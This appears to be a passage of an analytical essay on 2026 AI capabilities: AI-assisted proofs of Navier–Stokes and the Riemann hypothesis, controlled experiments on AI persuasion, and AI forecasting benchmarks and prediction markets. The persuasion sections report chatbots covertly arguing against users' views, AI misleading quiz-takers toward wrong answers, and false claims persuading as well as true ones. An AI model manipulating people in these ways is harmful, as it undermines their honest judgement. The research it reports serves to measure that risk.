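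Experts thought some of these ten results were less original than they first appeared. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller pointed out that a proof about packing balls in high dimensions relied on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. A result in group theory combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. On this account, Astra's advantage was that it could work at length on combining known ideas. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems Astra had tried and failed to solve.

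### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. If the fluid doesn't have to stay smooth, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, and the equations then no longer describe a real fluid.

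On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force, and proving either one settles the question. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours in total, or a year's work for 440 people at 2,000 hours each, although an hour of a model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $6 million to $10 million.

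Mathematicians generally accept the proof because the Lean version compiled without errors. But it may have brought the answer forward by only months or a few years, because people were already close. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next to fall. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, were using AI tools on a related problem. They were building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, but it denies having seen their work.

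On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for manuscripts that nobody has checked. If checking each manuscript took one expert a month, checking all 722 would take about 60 years of expert work.

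### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 results came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the number of primes up to any given point is as close as possible to a known estimate.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

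- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's version.
- Several separate programs accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

This is unusually strong evidence that the theorem is true. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

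Alpöge's contribution makes it harder to tell how far Claude surpassed people. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he hasn't mastered. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof on the same day after almost 12 years of work without AI. His proof is 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the proof credible and without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

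If Masullo's draft holds up, one person proved the same theorem unaided, and Claude's clearest advantage was speed. If it fails, Alpöge and Claude proved something that no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years. In either case, their proof goes beyond known methods more clearly than OpenAI's earlier results do. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that, at first glance, he thought the new proof was completely different.

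On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. When Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had checked the result, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### Effects beyond the proofs

AI has had a large effect on mathematics. It has settled hundreds of open problems since September, and understanding a proof is now often the slow step. James Maynard, also of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes manuscript. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas they can use elsewhere, so much of the benefit won't come until people, perhaps with AI's help, work out the ideas in the new proofs.

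None of these theorems has yet had a documented effect outside mathematics and theoretical computer science. Many published results already assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and computers had confirmed it for trillions of cases. A proof makes those results certain but changes few calculations. Engineers will keep using the Navier–Stokes equations, because a real fluid never reaches infinite speed. Buckmaster hopes that understanding the equations better will improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) likewise describes faster discoveries in medicine and engineering as a possibility.

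Cryptography may be the first exception, since the security of a code can depend on a mathematical problem being hard. In July, Anthropic reported cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Claude at a cost of $100,000, according to Willison. If people rely on a code to protect their money or messages, a weakness in it can matter as soon as somebody finds it.

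## Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion changes people directly, whereas a new theorem has little effect until people find a use for it. An AI system that could talk people into almost anything could gain money, votes and helpers even if it started with none. Until recently there was little sign of such an ability. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Newer models do much better in live conversation.

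### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

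In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Each effect is how much more the participants' ratings shifted than the control group's.

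The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from facts and evidence. They competed with four groups of people:

- Random laypeople: 132 online workers, chosen to represent the British population.
- Selected laypeople: 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- Professional canvassers: 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
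- Elite debaters: 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
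| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on average, about 50% more than the uncoached debaters did. It was ahead on all ten topics, and no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

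For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their average effect rose by about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and AI was still more persuasive.

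This is a strong result because the human persuaders were skilled, prepared and well paid. But they were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that AI might not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust.

### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only about 55 words. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between these restricted models and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

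AI's lead in these experiments therefore came from speed, and its arguments were no better than the debaters' when both sides wrote at the same pace. Typing may also have put the debaters at a disadvantage, since at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute they could have said about 240 words in 95 seconds, nearly as many as the AI wrote. The chat system prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A spoken contest would be a fairer test of skill, although AI systems can talk too, and campaigns increasingly rely on text.

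Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. They used software to count checkable claims, true or false. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

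An earlier experiment on nearly 77,000 British participants had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, models told to fill their answers with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The correlation can't show that making more claims causes more persuasion. Persuaders who made more claims also wrote more words, and slowing the AI also changed how much it wrote and how many claims it made. A correlation between 13 group averages can also be much stronger than the correlation between individual conversations. In the earlier study, the number of claims explained only 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

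The number of claims alone doesn't seem to explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12, yet it only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won, so the debaters must have made up the difference in some other way. A better test would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping speed and length the same.

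If more claims do cause more persuasion, the returns probably diminish. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted persuasion to the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, so adding another 4.2 would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual rate of about 50 words per claim, the participant would have to read nearly 6,000 words.

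False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims, so an audience's judgement gives little protection against an AI that makes things up. In the earlier study, telling GPT-4o to use more facts reduced the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%.

### Donations to charity

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. They could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023.

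Hackenburg and colleagues found that, compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21p) and the canvassers increased it by 6.6% (about 7p). Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

AI's lead on questionnaires didn't guarantee this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. In the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told Claude to focus on what each donation would achieve.

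The amounts were very small, though. The firm's real campaign had raised about £36 per donor, and people may give away part of an unexpected £1 much more readily than their own savings. Canvassers also usually work face to face, and people may find it harder to refuse in person.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. The 2,782 people who answered the policy questions had held their conversations five to ten months earlier (median ten). Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

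So AI kept a small lead, and the lasting effect makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations didn't last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers detected no effect of either AI or the canvassers on how much participants gave.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the 77,000-person study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, while in the newer study about 15% remained after ten months. Conversations in the last week before an election would therefore help a campaign much more than those held the previous winter.

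### Persuasiveness and reach

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have the conversation:

average shift = share of people reached × shift per conversation.

If 5% of voters had a conversation like those in the experiments and 1.9 points of the effect remained, average opinion would move by about 0.1 point on a 100-point scale (0.05 × 1.9).

| Share of voters reached | Average shift straight afterwards | Average shift ten months later |
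|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.65 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

The number of people an AI talks to limits how much its persuasion can change. If it talks to only 1% of voters, it can change at most 1% of votes, even if it persuades all of them.

Recent campaigns suggest that 1% is realistic for text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day with American voters. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at a firm that runs such chatbots, said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation about as long as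 those in the experiments.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't remove. A campaign would spend about a quarter to a half less on each voter it persuades, which is useful but far from enough to transform politics.

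A chatbot already has the attention of people who ask it for advice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Yale University study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users before the American midterm elections of November 2026. When the researchers let them use chatbots to learn about the elections, 36% asked for help in choosing a candidate. After users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were biased or whether anyone followed them. In a Pew Research Center survey in October, 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information.

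If that share grows, much of the influence could go to the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could decide which positions its model will argue for. If rival campaigns use the same few models, their efforts may cancel out, but the companies' choices would affect both sides.

### What repeated contact could change

The experiments mostly measured a single conversation on each topic, whereas many people talk to chatbots every day. Suppose that each conversation adds g points and that a share k of the effect survives until the next one. Straight after each conversation, the total effect would settle at

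g / (1 − k).

If people had one conversation a month, with g at 12.9 and k at 0.4, the effect would eventually reach 21.5 points after each conversation and fall to 8.6 just before the next. If 5% of voters took part, average opinion would stay shifted by about 0.4 to 1.1 points, which is four to eleven times the lasting effect of one conversation.

The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because people may have heard all the good arguments by then. In one experiment, people took a quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human argued for particular answers. Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions, but the humans did not. But people may also come to trust an assistant that has been useful for months, as they trust a friend or a doctor.

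The best field evidence so far comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

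Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is a good reason to doubt that a biased assistant would quietly change many people's politics within two months. It is weaker evidence about repeated open persuasion, since most people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Two months is also too short to tell what a trusted assistant could do over several years.

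### Elections and campaigns

Researchers have also tested AI persuaders on voters before elections. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), conversations before the 2024 American election moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, similar conversations moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in 25 participants in the United States and about one in ten in the other two countries changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that voting intentions aren't votes. In the United States, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

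Even effects this small could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. If 1% of those voters had talked to a chatbot, one in 25 of them had switched, and a third of the switches had lasted, about 800 people would have voted differently. This assumes that all the switches were in the same direction and that the other side had no chatbot of its own.

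The documented campaigns provide no evidence that AI persuasion has changed an election result. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a chatbot to message more than a million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group targeted voters identified as undecided. The messages led to more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Even if one in ten of the voters in those conversations had switched, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, only about 1,000 votes would have changed, and Taylor won by a large margin.

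Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Analysts and strategists judged that the advertisements didn't sway voters, but some of the losing candidates might have lost by more without them.

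Conventional text messages are a useful benchmark because researchers have measured their effect on real behaviour. They increased turnout in the 2018 American midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. A trial in Benin, registered as *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, gave people access to chatbots in April and May 2026, and its main outcomes include turnout and choice of candidate. Such trials could measure AI's effect on votes.

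Evidence on foreign propaganda is similarly incomplete. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion is still an open question. Tadepalli makes the stronger claim that success in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. No large effect has been demonstrated, but a shift of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect in ordinary opinion polls.

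### Persuading people against their own interests

The new experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Most of them measured opinions about public policy, and participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. The donation experiment did involve a sacrifice, but only of a £1 bonus and for a cause most people regard as good.

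The quiz experiment is a closer test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans even when it argued for wrong answers, and the people it misled scored lower on a quiz they were taking for a reward. But the stakes were again small, and the quiz-takers didn't know they were acting against their interests. It is much harder to persuade someone to do something they know will harm them.

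People sometimes lose far larger sums to fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. The criminals succeeded because he thought he was following his managers' instructions. Imitating someone's face and voice is a different skill from arguing well, and fraudsters also steal large sums without such imitations.

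The experiments also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, since the slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters. However, that contest used general-purpose AI models. The Decoder reports that additional training made models more persuasive in the earlier study, so systems built to persuade might do better.

Their prediction has become less secure because AI has since beaten trained people at ordinary persuasion by text. In a direct test, participants would receive a sum that matters to them, perhaps £200, and keep it unless they agreed to give it to the persuader for nothing. AI would compete with experienced salespeople, by voice as well as by text. If AI got several times as much money as the salespeople did, the prediction would be wrong.

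## Forecasts of world events and profits from prediction

Forecasting is the other task at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people. It is easier to test than persuasion because forecasts can be scored against what happens. AI systems have matched the best human forecasters in several comparisons, but no comparison yet shows them clearly ahead.

### How forecasts are scored

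The most common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning and another gives 0.9. If the candidate wins, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.01. If the candidate loses, they score 0.49 and 0.81. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

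If the true chance of an event is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. When the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster answers 0.7 and has an average squared error of 0.21, while a forecaster who answers 0.9 averages 0.25.

Small differences in skill are therefore hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose two people forecast many independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The one who always answers 0.7 beats the one who always answers 0.8 by an average of only 0.01 per question, while chance shifts the difference on any single question by about 0.09. It takes more than 300 questions to tell them apart with much confidence.

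The usual human benchmark is superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave that name to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. The team won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

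### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which are about how published figures such as share prices or counts of violent events will change. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many of these questions are about one-off events.

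In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final answer. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In early results for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. That is less surprising, because forecasters can do well on those questions by looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

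These results show parity with the superforecasters, not superiority. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the xAI and DeepMind systems. Tests like these can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because there are too few questions. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and may change as more events are decided.

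In an institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original project, sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, makes three objections to the comparison.

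The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, so AI systems that improve every month are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to adjust for differences in the questions, and it acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time.

The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams and update as news comes in, and teams beat individuals in the original project's randomised trials. The lack of teamwork matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

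Good Judgment's last objection is that the questions are too easy to answer from data. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political risks for which there is little data. In that work, it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters, though it admits the sample is small.

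The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would fix the first problem, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment argues that another round of the same design would just become outdated again, and it wants a continuous contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

### Beating the market price

ForecastBench also gives forecasters a large hint by including with each market question the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 36%. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

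In a pseudonymous forum post in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examines how much the entrants' forecasts add to the market price. Of 527 entrants with enough decided market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for the few that would pass such a test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when Dominus tested it separately without that correction. Dominus considers the separate tests fair because other people had already singled out these two entrants. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on the same benchmark.

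The test is harsher than Dominus describes. Dominus writes that the 442 entrants did worse than the price they were given, but the scoring compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. On the public leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat the older price, although some were probably lucky. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard because entrants in its tournament have tools. A system that can search the web can look up the latest price.

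Simple systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus found that the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by copying it. No such experiment exists for the leading systems, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they depend on prices.

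The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. So parity on market questions partly means that people and machines made equally good adjustments to the market price, though on different questions. The superforecasters beat the market's average Brier score by 0.017 on only 57 decided questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on a later set. The difference between these margins, 0.005, is half as large as the one that took more than 300 questions to detect in the example above.

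Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006, so the superforecasters gained almost nothing over the market. If they had been wrong, they would have had the worst possible score.

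### Live contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, against a team of the ten best bots, which it selects by their results on other questions. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it in comments. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. When an event happens, the bot team's score is

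100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

so zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' typical probability for an outcome to which the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
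| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros have been ahead of the bots every time, but their leads in both 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot in the summer round, down from nine in spring. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way on the gap between the teams, so either team could really have been several points better. Metaculus says that bot makers' software for research and reasoning began to help much more in late 2025.

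This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench, because the people worked on the same questions at the same time and could learn from each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as showing a large human lead, but the 2026 results no longer show one.

In September 2026, AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Earlier in the summer, Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winner at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

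The cup is a weaker test than the match against the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and a season has only about fifty questions. A bot made by the start-up Preseen came third in the spring cup but was about 40th partway through the summer cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus (2026) lists the next cup as running until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

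### Conditional and long-range questions

Governments and companies usually want to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts, who are preparing a new test, thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

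Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. Suppose that voters turn to the opposition because the economy is bad, and the economy stays bad for another year. A forecaster would be right to expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, but the opposition's victory wouldn't be the cause. One remedy is to forecast the economy under every combination of the other factors, changing only the election result each time. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI.

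Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game from that point many times to measure the effect of that change. The method can show whether a system confuses causes with correlations, though skill in a game may not carry over to real policy.

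There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts, because researchers would have to wait years for the outcomes. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has tested this rigorously. When Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These forecasts agree closely, but they could all be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest that will test forecasts up to a year ahead and is open to AI systems.

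Both human and AI forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September, so the Brier score for that forecast is about 0.90, close to the worst possible. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They normally start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when progress is accelerating.

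### The verdict on the forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands. The best AI systems match trained people on short-range questions, and nobody has shown that they do meaningfully better. The bot team improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then by only one. We would expect these results if AI were about to level off near the human limit, but the margin of error is six points, so two seasons are too few to tell whether progress has stopped or only paused.

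The Pros may also be getting better as AI does, since top forecasters already use it for research. The superforecasters' 2024 answers are a better comparison in this respect, because they had much weaker AI tools. The prediction would be wrong if AI systems without access to market prices built up a large lead over a team with 2024 tools on several hundred questions about politics and war. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected a decisive answer within two years.

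### Winnings on prediction markets

Profit seems like a good measure of forecasting skill, since a trader has to be more accurate than the people on the other side of the bet. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times calls Summer's return the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

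A modest advantage could be enough to produce this result. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance of an event and a trader correctly estimates 56%, the middle of Alexander's three estimates of how far AI might get. The trader's money grows fastest in the long run if they stake 12% of it on each bet. It then typically grows by about 0.7% per bet, ignoring fees. After some 1,500 successive bets, it would have grown 55,000-fold, as Summer's did. An AI system can look for that many opportunities in seven months, which a person would struggle to do.

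Luck could also turn $35 into $1.94 million. If every bet were fair, a gambler's average wealth would stay at $35, so the chance of reaching $1.94 million would be at most 1 in 55,000. Among a million people who gambled that aggressively, up to 18 would get there without any skill. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, and newspapers write about the winners. Summer's case is stronger than an anonymous winner's because two of Preseen's bots finished in the top five of Metaculus's spring contest for bots. But a fair estimate of what AI forecasters earn would have to include everyone who tried the same thing and lost.

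FutureSearch, the start-up whose system came fifth in the cup, has reported smaller gains. Its Kalshi portfolio, which began with $100,000, rose 6%, or about $6,000, between June and September. The company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. A post on Astral Codex Ten accepts the claim but acknowledges that the result could be luck. Outsiders can't tell whether it was luck without knowing the number of bets and the size of the losses along the way.

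These profits also can't grow for long. With $1.94 million, the trader in the example would stake more than $230,000 on the next bet, but a mispriced market may absorb only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A second 55,000-fold gain would have made the Kalshi winner more than $100 billion, but he told Alexander he couldn't repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

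### The Medallion fund

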